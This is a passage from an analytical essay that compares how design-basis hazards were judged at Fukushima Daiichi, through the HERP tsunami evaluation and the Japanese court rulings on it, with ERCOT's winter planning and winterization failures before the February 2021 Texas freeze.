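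TEPCO's defenders first question the quality of the evidence. HERP's evaluation rested on three earthquakes, none of them off Fukushima. Some experts thought the northern and southern parts of the trench differed in important ways, for example in the wedges of sediment that pile up where one plate scrapes beneath another. The Central Disaster Prevention Council, another government body, left the evaluation out of official disaster planning. According to the National Research Council, HERP's own 2005 hazard map gave a maximum magnitude of only 7.7 to 8.0 for earthquakes off Fukushima and neighbouring Miyagi.

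But HERP's evaluation came out of three rounds of committee discussion among leading Japanese specialists. Kaido says that none of the seismologists who testified at the executives' criminal trial challenged its conclusion. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court found that the arguments for a difference between north and south were only conjecture. It also noted that the JSCE had put its 2002 method together without examining whether there was a source off Fukushima. The absence of such a source from the method is therefore not evidence against HERP's evaluation.

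Neither side had established its case. TEPCO asked for proof that the trench off Fukushima could produce a large tsunami, but it had never had proof that the trench could not, which its design tsunami assumed. The main support for that assumption was a 400-year record with no such earthquake there. If these earthquakes occur once every 500 years on average, a 400-year record has a 45% chance of containing none.

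HERP's evaluation also seriously underestimated the possible earthquake. It gave a tsunami magnitude of 8.2, but the 2011 earthquake had one of 9.1 and broke several sections of the fault at once. Still, a plant owner needed to know only whether water could rise above 10 m, and the evaluation led to the right answer on that.

### "There was time for more research"

The case for waiting is stronger than it sounds today. If the evaluation was right, the chance of an earthquake off Fukushima was about 0.2% a year, or 1% over five years. The JSCE had written the method that every Japanese plant used, so it was a natural body to ask. NISA knew of the evaluation and did not order anything. An engineer who expected a reliable answer in 2013 could reasonably choose to build the right wall then instead of the wrong one in 2010.

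The weakness is that TEPCO kept the reactors running during the study and added no protection against the higher tsunami, so the public bore the whole risk. By 2008 the evaluation was already six years old. The period from its publication to a finished wall might have been 15 years, with a 3% chance of an earthquake off Fukushima in that time. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court was prepared to accept that asking the JSCE was reasonable to some extent, but it held that leaving the plant unprotected for years was a breach of duty.

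Researchers also disagreed about what remained uncertain. TEPCO's March 2011 briefing paper cited 2010 research to support the view that reassessing the risk off north-eastern Japan would take another two or three years. Yuichi Namegaya, who had done that research, told Kageyama that determining the extent of the risk did need more time but that the danger was already clear.

### "No proportionate remedy would have worked"

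The remaining dispute is over what precautions would have cost and whether they would have worked. If the only options were to shut down the plant or build a large sea wall, TEPCO could only have stopped six reactors because of a contested report or started a wall that would not have been ready by March 2011. The Supreme Court added in 2022 that even a finished wall would have failed. Designers would have built it to stop the calculated tsunami, which crossed the site's edge only on the south-east. The real tsunami also came in from the east and was up to 5.5 m deep around the main buildings, compared with a calculated 2.6 m.

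The calculation is fair for a wall, but it ignores cheaper steps. The National Research Council listed several that would have disturbed the site much less than work on the harbour:

- moving the seawater pumps to protect them from flooding;
- putting generators, batteries and switchgear higher up;
- sealing the entrances to buildings;
- installing additional backup equipment on higher ground.

The council added that these might not have been enough. Watertight doors, for example, could well have broken if they were only just strong enough for the calculated flood. Water pressure increases with depth, so still water 5.5 m deep would push on a 2 m high door with nearly three times the force of water 2.6 m deep, and the impact of the wave or of floating cars would add to that. Ordinary engineering allowances might have saved some of the doors, but nobody can now test this.

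Higher power supplies are harder to dismiss, because equipment well above the water stays dry whatever the flood's exact depth. The land behind the plant rose to 30 m or more. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 and its distribution panel stayed dry, and TEPCO used them to supply Units 5 and 6, both of which reached cold shutdown on 20 March. Those two reactors had been shut down before the earthquake and gave off much less heat than Units 1 to 3, so their crews had more time. Even so, the working generator and panel made a great difference. It seems more likely than not that a similar installation for Units 1 to 3, with cables already in place, would have made the accident much smaller, although explosions or human error could still have made it fail.

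All this was ordinary technology in 2008. TEPCO had made parts of the buildings at Fukushima Daini watertight after its 2002 calculation. The defence is right that TEPCO could not have finished a sea wall in time, but that argument does not apply to smaller works, for which the company had 32 months.

### The rulings

Japanese courts have ruled on these arguments in the prosecution of TEPCO executives, in evacuees' claims against the state, and in a claim by TEPCO's shareholders that former directors should reimburse the company.

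| Date | Court | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Were three former executives criminally negligent? | Acquitted |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | Did the state owe evacuees damages for not ordering protection? | No, by three judges to one |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Did former directors owe TEPCO damages? | Yes, 13.3 trillion yen from four of them |
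| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Should the acquittals stand? | Yes, for the two surviving defendants |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Should the 13.3 trillion yen order stand? | No |
| January 2026 | Supreme Court | Did the state owe damages in further evacuee cases? | Appeals dismissed |

In their claims against the state, the evacuees argued that once the HERP evaluation was out, the industry minister should have used his legal power to order an unsafe plant to make repairs or stop operating. High courts had agreed with them in three of the four lawsuits that reached the Supreme Court, according to JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association. On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state did not have to pay damages. The majority said the 2008 calculation was reasonable and allowed for the worst case then imaginable. It reasoned that the minister would have ordered a sea wall, because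 before 2011 Japanese operators protected plants by keeping the site dry, and that a wall of the expected size would not have prevented the accident. The court did not decide whether the state should have foreseen the tsunami.

Judge Mamoru Miura dissented. By Kaido's account, he considered the evaluation reliable enough to base countermeasures on, and thought they should include waterproofing. His position seems stronger on the engineering. The majority treated industry practice before 2011 as the limit of what a regulator could have demanded, but the complaint was that the regulator had accepted that practice. TEPCO's own work at Fukushima Daini also suggests that watertight rooms were already within industry practice. The majority's view is easier to defend as a legal rule, since a court that asks what an ideal regulator would have ordered can justify almost any claim after an accident.

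Less than a month later, the Tokyo District Court reached a very different conclusion from the same facts. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that the court found "considerable scientific reliability" in the evaluation, and held that nuclear operators must prevent a severe accident even if it is only a remote possibility. The judges had visited the plant and identified places where TEPCO could have waterproofed buildings. They ordered four former directors to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen (about $97 billion), and cleared a fifth because he had held office too briefly. The directors could not pay such a sum, so the order mattered mainly as a finding of fault.

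The Tokyo High Court overturned the District Court's ruling on 6 June 2025. Presiding judge Toshikazu Kino said that TEPCO should have respected the evaluation, but that it was not enough to oblige the company to start construction quickly, as Nuclear Engineering International reports. Hamabe, a law professor, explains in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* that the court relied on the uncertainty among seismologists and on the omission of the evaluation from official disaster planning. He prefers the District Court's ruling and fears that directors will conclude that neglect carries no penalty. He acknowledges that the High Court also raised the possibility of holding current directors liable if a similar accident happened again. The same inaction might therefore be a breach today, because the damage a tsunami can do is now well known.

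The criminal case had to meet the highest standard. Prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' review panel twice voted to prosecute three former executives over, among other things, the deaths of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation. CNIC, an anti-nuclear group, describes the long trial in *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court doubted that the evaluation was objectively reliable, and took the question to be whether it would have justified a shutdown. The acquittals became final on 5 March 2025, when the Supreme Court found that the evaluation would not have made people recognize a giant tsunami as a realistic possibility. The former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died the previous October. In *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, the criminal-law scholar Masahide Maeda (2025) considers the outcome to be what existing Japanese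 case law on negligence would lead one to expect.

Other evacuees' cases have followed the 2022 ruling. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court rejected a claim against the state (*福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件*, 2024). It found that the claim failed whether or not the HERP evaluation had made the tsunami foreseeable, and that the Jogan evidence had not made it foreseeable. The judgment became final on 22 January 2026. The education ministry's *前回審査会（第 69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026) lists eight High Court judgments, covering about 1,900 plaintiffs, that became final that day, while *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* counts nine lawsuits. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court again cleared the state and ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to 103 people (Jiji Press' *国の責任認めず、東電のみ賠償命令*). TEPCO was liable without a finding of negligence because Japanese law makes nuclear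 operators pay for accident damage regardless of fault.

The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court after the June 2025 reversal, and no ruling had been reported by autumn 2026. Their case is the most likely to settle whether the directors were at fault under civil law.

A verdict in a director's favour is weak evidence about the plant's engineering. A court can think the plant was badly defended and still clear a defendant, because the evidence fell short of the legal standard or because the plaintiffs could not prove that protection would have worked. The commission that Japan's parliament set up to investigate the accident did not use such a standard, and it called the accident a "manmade disaster". JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* contrasts this conclusion with the High Court's.

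### When contested evidence should lead to action

Much of the argument comes from treating two decisions as one. Revising a design basis is expensive and hard to undo, so it makes sense to ask for good evidence. Provisional protection is cheaper, lasts only until the study is finished, and should need much less. Suppose that w is the probability that the new evidence is right, F the chance that the hazard strikes during the period in question if it is right, e the chance that the protection would work, L the loss and c the cost. The protection is worth having if

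w × F × e × L > c

Here L is the 13.3 trillion yen that the District Court awarded, and e is assumed to be a half. Over the five years of a study, F is about 1%. If waterproofing and a few generators on the hill cost 1 billion yen (an invented figure), the inequality holds when w is greater than about 1.5%, so TEPCO would have had to be more than 98% sure that HERP was wrong to be justified in doing nothing. If a sea wall cost 100 billion yen and protected the plant for 20 years, F would be about 4% and the threshold would rise to 37%. A manager who thought the evaluation had one chance in five of being right should therefore have bought the waterproofing and generators but not the wall.

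The formula is crude. It overstates the benefit of protection by assuming that every earthquake off Fukushima would flood the plant and cause a full accident. It also leaves out harm that no court put a monetary value on. Nobody in 2008 knew L, though a nuclear company hardly needed the exact figure to know that a meltdown would ruin it. The cheap steps would still be justified unless the costs were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

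A more serious objection is that warnings are common. An operator with a dozen plants receives many alarming papers about earthquakes, floods, fires and volcanoes. Most turn out to be wrong, and it cannot pay to act on all of them. The one that came true is also easy to pick out in hindsight. This is a good reason to ignore a single unreviewed paper, but a much weaker reason to ignore HERP. Few warnings come from the official national body on the subject, and fewer still come with a calculation by the operator's own affiliate showing water around the reactor buildings.

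Who estimates w matters as much as the formula. TEPCO would have paid for the protection, and it also chose what question to study, who would review it and when the answer was due. Even an honest manager in that position will tend to find the evidence unconvincing. The National Research Council concluded that operators and regulators must act promptly when new information substantially changes a plant's risk, but it did not say how certain the information has to be. Fixing the trigger in advance could reduce the problem. For example, a rule could require interim protection whenever a recognized scientific body publishes a hazard estimate above the design basis, and allow its removal if later research shows that the estimate was wrong. Under such a rule, TEPCO could still have sent the evaluation to the JSCE in 2008, but it would have had to protect its power supplies first.

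## How Texas planned for winter before 2021

Planners in Texas had far better records of cold weather than Japanese engineers had of tsunamis. Texas weather stations have public temperature records going back more than a century, including the state's worst freezes. Yet the worst case that ERCOT, the grid operator, planned for in the winter of 2020–21 was milder than several winters on record. ERCOT published its calculations three months before the disaster, so each number can be compared with what happened.

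### The assessment, line by line

In its Seasonal Assessment of Resource Adequacy for that winter, ERCOT (2020) counted 82,513 MW of resources. The grid's own gas, coal, nuclear and hydroelectric plants accounted for most of this, 67,529 MW. Plants that could also serve other grids, or that mainly supplied private industrial networks, added about 6,800 MW, and imports added 838 MW. Wind and solar made up the remaining 7,400 MW or so.

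ERCOT counted wind farms at 43% of their nameplate capacity on the coast, 32% in the Panhandle and 19% elsewhere. Nameplate capacity is the most a wind farm can produce in a good wind. On this basis, ERCOT expected 7,070 MW of winter supply from roughly 28,800 MW of turbines, including some not yet in service.

ERCOT forecast a peak demand of 57,699 MW, based on the average weather at the time of each winter's peak from 2004 to 2018 and adjusted for economic growth. This was about 8,200 MW below the winter record of 65,915 MW, set in January 2018. Subtracting the forecast from the resources left 24,814 MW in reserve.

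ERCOT then took off 8,616 MW for plants that would be out of service. Of this, 4,074 MW was planned maintenance and 4,542 MW was breakdowns, both averaged over weekday mornings in the previous three winters. That still left 16,198 MW. It ran three harsher cases in the same way, and FERC and NERC, the body that sets US grid reliability standards, later worked out a fifth:

| Case | Peak demand (MW) | Plants out (MW) | Wind shortfall (MW) | Left over (MW) |
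|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak | 57,699 | 8,616 | 0 | 16,198 |
| Forecast peak, very low wind | 57,699 | 8,616 | 5,279 | 10,919 |
| Extreme peak, typical outages | 67,208 | 9,413 | 0 | 5,892 |
| Extreme peak, extreme outages | 67,208 | 13,953 | 0 | 1,352 |
| All of the extremes together | 67,208 | 13,953 | 5,279 | −3,927 |

The extreme peak, 67,208 MW, was the demand that the winter weather of 2011 would have produced in the larger economy of 2020. For the extreme outage figure, ERCOT started with the same maintenance outages and added 5,339 MW of ordinary breakdowns, including gas shortages at plants in north Texas, and another 4,540 MW to reach the 95th percentile of recent breakdowns.

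ERCOT took its 95th-percentile figure for breakdowns from ordinary winter weekday mornings, between about 6 and 10 o'clock. Breakdowns exceed that level on one such morning in twenty, or about three times in a normal winter. ERCOT added some gas shortages from the cold snap of January 2018, but the figure was still much closer to a bad winter weekday than to a disaster.

Even so, the 1,352 MW in the fourth case was below 2,300 MW, the level under which ERCOT thought it might have to declare an energy emergency. This was not a forecast of blackouts, because a grid operator has several steps to take before it cuts anyone off. The case in the last row was a forecast of blackouts, but FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) gives it only in a footnote, as the result ERCOT would have reached if it had combined low wind with the other two extremes. ERCOT's neighbour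 MISO, which runs the grid from Louisiana to the Canadian border, did publish a case that winter in which it fell 5,591 MW short.

ERCOT wrote that the assessment was "not intended to indicate the likelihood" of any case, so readers could not tell whether 1,352 MW was a once-a-decade or once-a-century result. Pete Warnken, the manager in charge, said his team had studied extreme conditions and believed there was enough generation.

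### The 49.8% margin

The best-known number from that winter does not appear in ERCOT's assessment. NERC published it in its own *Winter Reliability Assessment* for 2020–21, using slightly different inputs. NERC had 82,284 MW of resources. It reduced the forecast peak of 57,699 MW by 2,764 MW, the amount of demand that customers had agreed to drop on request, which left 54,935 MW. The reserve margin is the surplus divided by that demand:

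(82,284 − 54,935) / 54,935 = 27,349 / 54,935 ≈ 49.8%

NERC's reference level for Texas was 13.75%, so the grid appeared to have more than three times the cushion it needed.

The formula assumes normal weather and doesn't subtract capacity for plants that are broken or under maintenance. It also counts a gas plant as available even if its owner has no firm contract for gas, although such plants are the most likely to run out of fuel in a cold snap. FERC and NERC criticized this assumption after the disaster.

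The margin had been 35.9% a year earlier. Most of the rise came from a lower demand forecast. NERC's net demand figure fell by 7.8%, while resources rose by only 1.6%. If the demand figure had not changed, the new plants would have raised the margin to only about 38%.

NERC also noted on the same page that emergency measures might be needed if extreme demand coincided with extreme outages. The headline below that note was that ERCOT "anticipates no reliability issues" for the winter.

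### What happened instead

Demand reached 69,871 MW on 14 February, above the extreme forecast. ERCOT estimated that without load shedding it would have reached 76,819 MW the next day, a third above the normal forecast and 14% above the extreme one. Researchers at Texas A&M University estimated that it would have exceeded 80,000 MW (S&P Global, 2021). From the morning of 15 February to the early afternoon of 17 February, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable, about two and a half times the extreme outage figure.

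Analysts count lost wind and solar capacity in two ways, by nameplate capacity or by the capacity that planners expected to have. If every wind turbine in ERCOT's assessment had frozen at once, the loss would have been about 28,800 MW by nameplate capacity but 7,070 MW by expected capacity, because ERCOT had never relied on the rest. Some published outage totals for the freeze use nameplate capacity, and comparing them with the assessment makes the assessment's error look far larger than it was. The 34,000 MW total uses expected capacity, so it is the better figure to compare.

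The 34,000 MW still cannot simply be subtracted from ERCOT's 82,513 MW. Subtracting the estimated peak of 76,819 MW as well gives a shortfall of about 28,300 MW, but ERCOT never ordered more than 20,000 MW of load shedding. The calculation mixes a two-day average with a single hour's demand, and a wind estimate based on that week's weather with one based on a typical winter.

If ERCOT's worst case had used 76,819 MW of demand and kept the same 13,953 MW of outages, it would have shown a shortfall of about 8,300 MW instead of a surplus of 1,352 MW. So a better demand forecast would have been enough to predict blackouts, though much smaller ones than Texas had.

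ERCOT's larger error was in estimating outages. Its outage figures covered only thermal plants, but subtracting all 7,070 MW of expected wind from the 34,000 MW still leaves about 27,000 MW, nearly double the extreme case. Wind output averaged 3,100 MW while ERCOT was shedding load. That was less than half the expected amount but more than the 1,791 MW in the low-wind case, although output fell to about 500 MW at one point.

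### December 1989 and the length of the record

Whether ERCOT should have anticipated the freeze depends partly on how unusual the cold was. In *How unprecedented was the February 2021 Texas cold snap?*, Doss-Gollin, Farnham and colleagues (2021) asked how much heating Texans would have needed if each past cold snap had hit the state's current population.

Their main data were hourly temperatures since 1950 from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a computer model, on a grid of about 25 km. For each hour and each grid cell, they took the number of degrees by which the outdoor temperature fell below 65°F (18°C), a standard indoor temperature:

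heating demand = max(65 − T, 0)

An hour at 45°F scores 20 and an hour at 10°F scores 55. They averaged the cells' scores over the area of the Texas grid, weighting each cell by its 2020 population so that cold in Houston counted for more than cold in an empty county. They repeated this for periods from one hour to four days and took the worst value of each winter. Then they fitted a generalized extreme value distribution, a standard curve for yearly maxima, to the winters from 1950 to 2020. They left out 2021 so that the curve gave the odds a planner could have estimated beforehand.

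Doss-Gollin and colleagues found that the December 1989 freeze was substantially more severe than that of February 2021 over the worst six hours. Over two days, they call the freezes "approximately equally intense" in their results but put 1989 slightly ahead in their conclusion. Freezes in 1951, 1962 and 1983 would each have produced at least 90% as much heating demand as 2021 over one and two days. The 2011 freeze, which ERCOT used as its extreme, was "quite modest by comparison". A planner would have expected cold like that of 2021 more often than once in 50 years across most of the grid's territory, except in a band from south-central to south-east Texas that contains many of the state's people and gas plants.

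The study measures cold but not electricity or freezing rain, and its return periods depend on the method of estimation. It also covers only periods of up to four days, although the 2021 freeze was unusual for its length. A separate study led by Becky Bolinger, Colorado's assistant state climatologist, found that Waco stayed at or below freezing for eight days and Abilene for ten, both records in data since 1948. Her co-author John Nielsen-Gammon, the Texas state climatologist, thinks the duration was crucial because equipment that can survive a few hours of severe cold may not survive several days (Colorado State University, 2022). Bolinger's team still concluded that the extremes had precedents in 1899, 1983 and 1989. According to FERC and NERC, Houston's temperatures fell lower in 1989 than in 2021.

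All of these winters were outside ERCOT's window of 2004 to 2018. If 1951, 1962, 1983 and 1989 are the comparable freezes among the 71 winters from 1950 to 2020, such a freeze comes about once every 18 years, and a 15-year record has about a 42% chance of containing none. For an event that comes once in 75 years, the chance is 82%. FERC and NERC pointed out that the usual forecasting method makes this worse in the south, because planners draw both the normal and the extreme forecast from the same run of mostly mild winters. Demand there can jump when the temperature drops far enough for electric back-up heating to switch on, and records of mild winters don't include such days.

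ERCOT had some reason to prefer recent years. Texas's population and the way Texans heat their homes have changed since 1989, so old demand figures are of little use. But a planner can apply the old weather to the present population, as Doss-Gollin did. ERCOT had already done something similar when it scaled the 2011 winter up to the economy of 2020, and it could have done the same with 1989. Warming is a better argument for using recent years, because climate scientists expect it to make cold extremes rarer in most places. Doss-Gollin and colleagues, however, expect warming to affect peak heating demand much less than population growth, which a state agency projected at 40% between 2020 and 2050.

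### Is a 1-in-10-year case enough?

In November 2021, Andrew Dessler, an atmospheric scientist at Texas A&M, criticized ERCOT for again basing its estimate of extreme winter demand on 2011. The new estimate, 72,772 MW, was below what Texans had needed nine months earlier. Dessler told S&P Global that this was a "huge mistake" and that ERCOT looked at only the past 15 years. He estimated that the 2011 storm was a 1-in-10-year event and the 2021 storm a 1-in-75-year event. "They're rolling the dice," he said, though he added that the gamble would work nine times out of ten.

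FERC and NERC use the same odds in their terminology. They call ERCOT's extreme figure a "90/10" forecast, one with a 10% chance that actual demand will exceed it that winter. That is a reasonable case to study for a single season. The exceedance formula gives very different odds over several decades:

| Period | Chance of at least one 1-in-10-year event | Chance of at least one 1-in-75-year event |
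|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 65% | 13% |
| 20 years | 88% | 24% |
| 30 years | 96% | 33% |
| 40 years | 99% | 42% |

A power plant that runs for 40 years will probably face several winters worse than a 1-in-10-year case, and has a two-in-five chance of facing one like 2021's.

The 1-in-75 figure is uncertain. ERCOT told reporters in May 2021 that February had been "approximately a one-in-100 event", according to Utility Dive (2021), while most of Doss-Gollin's local estimates are under 50 years. The chance of at least one such event in 40 years is 33% at 1 in 100 and 55% at 1 in 50, both too high for a plant's owner to ignore.

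Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, disagreed with Dessler. He saw no value in "planning around half of your power plants being offline", since no grid could get through that. He is right that no affordable number of spare plants would cover such a loss. But the plants were offline because they, or the gas wells that fed them, had not been protected against cold, so the scenario would have been quite useful as a reason to insulate existing plants. Dessler's complaint was also mostly about demand, and a harsher demand scenario is easy to plan for.

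For winter 2022–23, ERCOT (2022) based its normal forecast on the winters of 2007 to 2021, which included the February 2021 disaster. If ERCOT kept using a 15-year window, February 2021 would drop out in the late 2030s, just as 1989 did.

### What investigators recommended after 1989 and 2011

In December 1989, the grid had fewer than three hours of rolling blackouts, in which the operator cuts power to one group of customers after another. NERC later reviewed the freezes since 1983 and found that gas plants had repeatedly run short of fuel and generating units had repeatedly frozen or failed to start.

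The same things happened in February 2011, when over 250 generating units across the Southwest failed, could not start or ran below their rated output. According to NERC's *February 2011 Southwest Cold Weather Event*, 4.4 million customers lost power at some point, with 1.3 million out at the worst moment. ERCOT shed load for more than seven hours. FERC (2011) told a public meeting that the grid had been through a very similar event in 1989. Its investigators found that many generators had failed to apply the lessons of earlier freezes about winterization, which means protecting a plant against cold with insulation, heating cables, windbreaks and enclosures.

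In FERC and NERC's *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011), the investigators made 26 recommendations about electricity. Several of them fit 2021 closely:

- inspect and maintain the insulation and the electric cables that keep pipes warm, and put up windbreaks;
- train operators for winter every year;
- find out what temperature each existing unit can stand;
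- design new plants to run at the lowest temperature ever recorded in the nearest city, allowing for wind;
- check which gas facilities must not lose power when the operator sheds load.

Investigators also told planners to study harsher cases. After a cold wave in 2014, NERC asked for winter assessments that tested the loss of varying amounts of gas-fired generation. After another cold wave in January 2018, FERC and NERC asked for studies that removed whole generating units, as happens in real cold snaps. ERCOT's outage figure for 2020–21, which included ordinary winter mornings, fell well short of those cases.

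In response to the 2011 freeze, ERCOT and the regional reliability body sent staff to 75 to 80 generating units a year, starting the following winter. The staff brought a checklist and suggested improvements. Owners had to declare each year that they had carried out their own winter plans. Frozen instruments took less generation offline in later cold snaps, so the visits may well have helped.

But staff could check only whether an owner was following its plan, and found it hard to judge whether the plan was any good. No rule set a common temperature for the plans to meet, and many owners did not know what temperature their own units could withstand. In 2020 ERCOT held the visits remotely because of the pandemic. For that winter, 147 of 153 owners and operators sent in the declaration. Seven reported unfinished work on 18 gas units, some of it not due until 23 December, and FERC and NERC saw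 no meaningful follow-up. They also found 35 units in ERCOT with no winterization plan. Most of the units that failed in February did so at temperatures above their owners' declared limits, so the recommendation to find out each unit's limit would not have been enough by itself.

### Why winterization stayed voluntary

When NERC asked the industry about a cold-weather standard after the 2011 report, generating companies objected to the cost and asked who would pay it. One commenter wrote that it might be another 30 years before a similar winter, and that the benefits should always outweigh the cost so that companies could spend scarce money on equally important things. Others said that market operators should pay for winter reliability if they wanted it. NERC's advice remained a voluntary guideline.

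The objection is stronger than it looks. Builders in the north put boilers and turbines inside buildings, but many southern plants leave them in the open because a building would trap too much heat in summer. Enclosing them costs money and can cause overheating in July, when Texas usually needs power most. The owner may also gain little, since the enclosure makes no difference in most winters. If the next severe freeze is 30 years away, many of the plants will have closed by then.

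In April 2021, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas made the calculation the commenter had asked for. They estimated that outages cost firms $6,733 per MWh and households $117.60 per MWh. Applying those figures to an average of 14,000 MW cut off for 70.5 hours gave a loss of $4.3 billion. If a severe freeze comes once in ten years, it is worth spending up to $430 million a year to prevent such losses. That figure is a limit on worthwhile spending, not an estimate of what winterization costs.

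Their calculation uses a high frequency for the storm and a low figure for the damage. Dessler's rate of once in ten years is for a storm like the one in 2011, and a storm like the one in 2021 is rarer. At a rate of once in 75 years, the same loss justifies spending only about $57 million a year. But $4.3 billion is a very low estimate of the damage. If that total consists only of losses to firms and households, the figures imply a household loss of roughly $40 million, or about $9 for each of the 4.5 million people who lost power. The calculation also puts no value on the deaths. Other estimates that the economists cite put the total damage at $80–130 billion, which would justify spending $1.1–1.7 billion a year at the once-in-75-years rate.

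The disagreement over how often such a storm comes changes the answer by a factor of seven or eight, and the disagreement over damage changes it by a factor of twenty to thirty. The industry argued mostly about frequency, and it could have been right about that and still wrong about the spending.

Even a generous estimate would not have persuaded an individual owner to insulate, though. The owner keeps the savings from skipping insulation and loses a few days of sales if the plant freezes, while customers lose their heating. FERC and NERC accepted part of the generators' argument and recommended in 2021 that markets or state regulators give owners a chance to recover the cost. By then, both the federal standards body and the state were writing mandatory rules.

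## Exceeding the design basis and failing are different things

FERC and NERC found that 81% of freeze-related generating unit outages in February 2021 happened while the air was warmer than the unit's stated design temperature. Much of the Texas failure was therefore not beyond the design basis in the strict sense. Conversely, earthquakes in 2007 and 2011 shook Japanese reactor buildings harder than their design values, and the safety systems kept working.

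### The 81% figure

To classify an outage, an analyst needs the air temperature when the unit failed and the lowest temperature at which the owner had said it could run. FERC and NERC count derates (forced cuts in output) and failures to start as well as full shutdowns. Their data cover Texas, MISO's southern region and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which extends as far north as North Dakota, so the 81% figure does not describe Texas alone.

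They also word the finding in three ways, applying it to freeze-related outages in the summary, to all outages in the analysis, and to generating units in the recommendations. Freezing caused 44.2% of the 4,124 outages, so under the first wording about 1,480 outages, or 36% of the total, were freezing failures within the stated limit. Under the second, about 3,340 outages of all kinds occurred within it. The first reading is safer because a design temperature concerns cold and has little to do with gas shortages.

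Half of the units that had a freezing failure never faced air colder than their design temperature during the event. The other half did, but many of their outages happened while the air was above that temperature (about 62%, if the two groups had equally many outages). Some of those outages may have resulted from damage done on an earlier, colder night.

Outages can be sorted this way only if the owner stated a temperature, and many owners did not know theirs. The worst-prepared units may therefore be missing, though it is hard to tell whether that raises or lowers the percentage. Stated temperatures also differ in meaning. According to slides by FERC and NERC staff, the federal standard approved six months after the freeze accepts a design value, a temperature at which the unit has run before, or the result of an engineering analysis. A unit that once ran through a dry, calm night at 10°F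 (−12°C) could truthfully report 10°F.

Another problem is that the figure counts only failures. Suppose that units spent 95% of the event above their stated temperatures (an invented number). Then 19% of the outages fell in 5% of the hours, and the failure rate per hour was

(0.19 / 0.05) / (0.81 / 0.95) ≈ 4.5

times higher below the limit than above it. On those assumptions the stated temperatures did contain information, since the risk rose a lot below them. But owners and grid operators had treated them as temperatures above which a unit would run, and that was wrong.

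Air temperature also leaves out the effect of wind. Wind can overcome the heating that keeps a pipe warmer than the air, although it cannot cool the pipe below air temperature. A heating cable with output q holds a pipe above air temperature by q/U, where U is the heat the pipe loses per degree of difference. If the cable keeps the pipe 40°F warmer than the air in calm conditions, the water freezes when the air reaches −8°F. If wind doubles U, the difference falls to 20°F, and the water freezes at 12°F. A unit with a stated limit of 0°F, based on the calm-air calculation, would then fail 12 degrees above that limit.

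Across the five cold spells that FERC and NERC compared, from 1983 to 2021, wind speeds averaged 10 to 15 mph and gusts averaged 22 to 30 mph. Texas plants therefore seldom get calm air in a hard freeze, so a temperature limit calculated for calm air seldom applies. FERC and NERC concluded that air temperature alone is not enough to predict whether a unit will run, and recommended that owners account for wind and precipitation when they state a limit.

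### Four kinds of failure

Write h for the size of the hazard, d for the design basis, and c for the size at which the system actually fails. The hazard exceeds the basis when h > d, but the system fails when h > c. The margin is c − d, and it can be negative. The failures in Texas and Japan fall into four kinds:

1. exceedance: the hazard is greater than the design basis, and greater than the system can take;
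2. overstated capacity: the hazard stays inside the basis, but the system is weaker than its owner claimed;
3. unlisted condition: the basis covers one quantity, such as temperature, and something else does the damage;
4. weak dependency: the system could have coped, but something that it needs has a lower basis and fails first.

The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi exceeded the plant's design basis, and the cold in Texas exceeded the design basis of some equipment there. At one 230 MW wind farm, the turbines shut down automatically when the air temperature fell below 5°F (−15°C). In SPP, 32 wind units cut out at their temperature limits. The equipment worked as specified, so no inspection would have found a fault. Manufacturers sell a cold-weather package that lets turbines run at lower temperatures, but the Texas owners FERC and NERC surveyed usually did not buy it. The only remedies for this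 kind of outage are a more demanding design basis or a plan for doing without the equipment.

Frozen instruments are a good example of overstated capacity. A steam plant measures pressure and water level through sensing lines, which are narrow tubes filled with standing water. If the water freezes, the control system receives a false reading and may cut the plant's output or shut it down, even though the boiler and turbine are fine. A frozen line at one Texas coal unit reduced its output from 932 MW to 360 MW. In MISO's region, six inches of tubing without insulation or heating cable caused an 899 MW gas unit to lose 238 MW and then shut down. A bare tube of still water freezes a little below 32°F whatever temperature the owner has stated for the plant, so any claim that the plant could run in colder weather was false while the tube stayed bare. Someone had to inspect the pipes, because setting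 a stricter design temperature would not have helped.

Ice on wind turbine blades was an unlisted condition. It unbalances the blades and distorts their shape, so the turbine produces less or shuts itself down. On 10 February, days before the worst cold, freezing rain reached Texas, and ice accounted for 67 of the 69 wind outages that FERC and NERC attributed to freezing that morning. Blades can ice up near 32°F, well above a 5°F cut-off. In ERCOT the iced turbines stayed out of service until temperatures rose above freezing late the following week.

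A temperature limit also has no length of time attached to it. Insulation slows the loss of heat but does not stop it. Take an insulated tank without a heater that starts at 60°F in air at 20°F, and suppose that the gap between the two shrinks by a factor of e every 24 hours. The water reaches freezing point after

24 × ln(40 / 12) ≈ 29 hours

so the tank survives a night at 20°F and fails on the second day, although the air has not become any colder. An owner who had only ever seen one-night freezes would have honest evidence that the tank was good to 20°F.

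A limit set for one unit cannot account for how many units fail at once. ERCOT's minimum fast reserve of 2,300 MW was set in 1988 to cover the simultaneous loss of two units. In three hours on the night of 14–15 February, Texas lost about another 6,000 MW of generation, mostly to freezing. Each failure looked like an ordinary breakdown from inside the plant, but the design basis did not include so many happening together.

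Weak dependencies can be put into the same notation. If a system cannot work without its supports, its real capacity is the smallest in the chain:

c = min(c_own, c_support1, c_support2, …)

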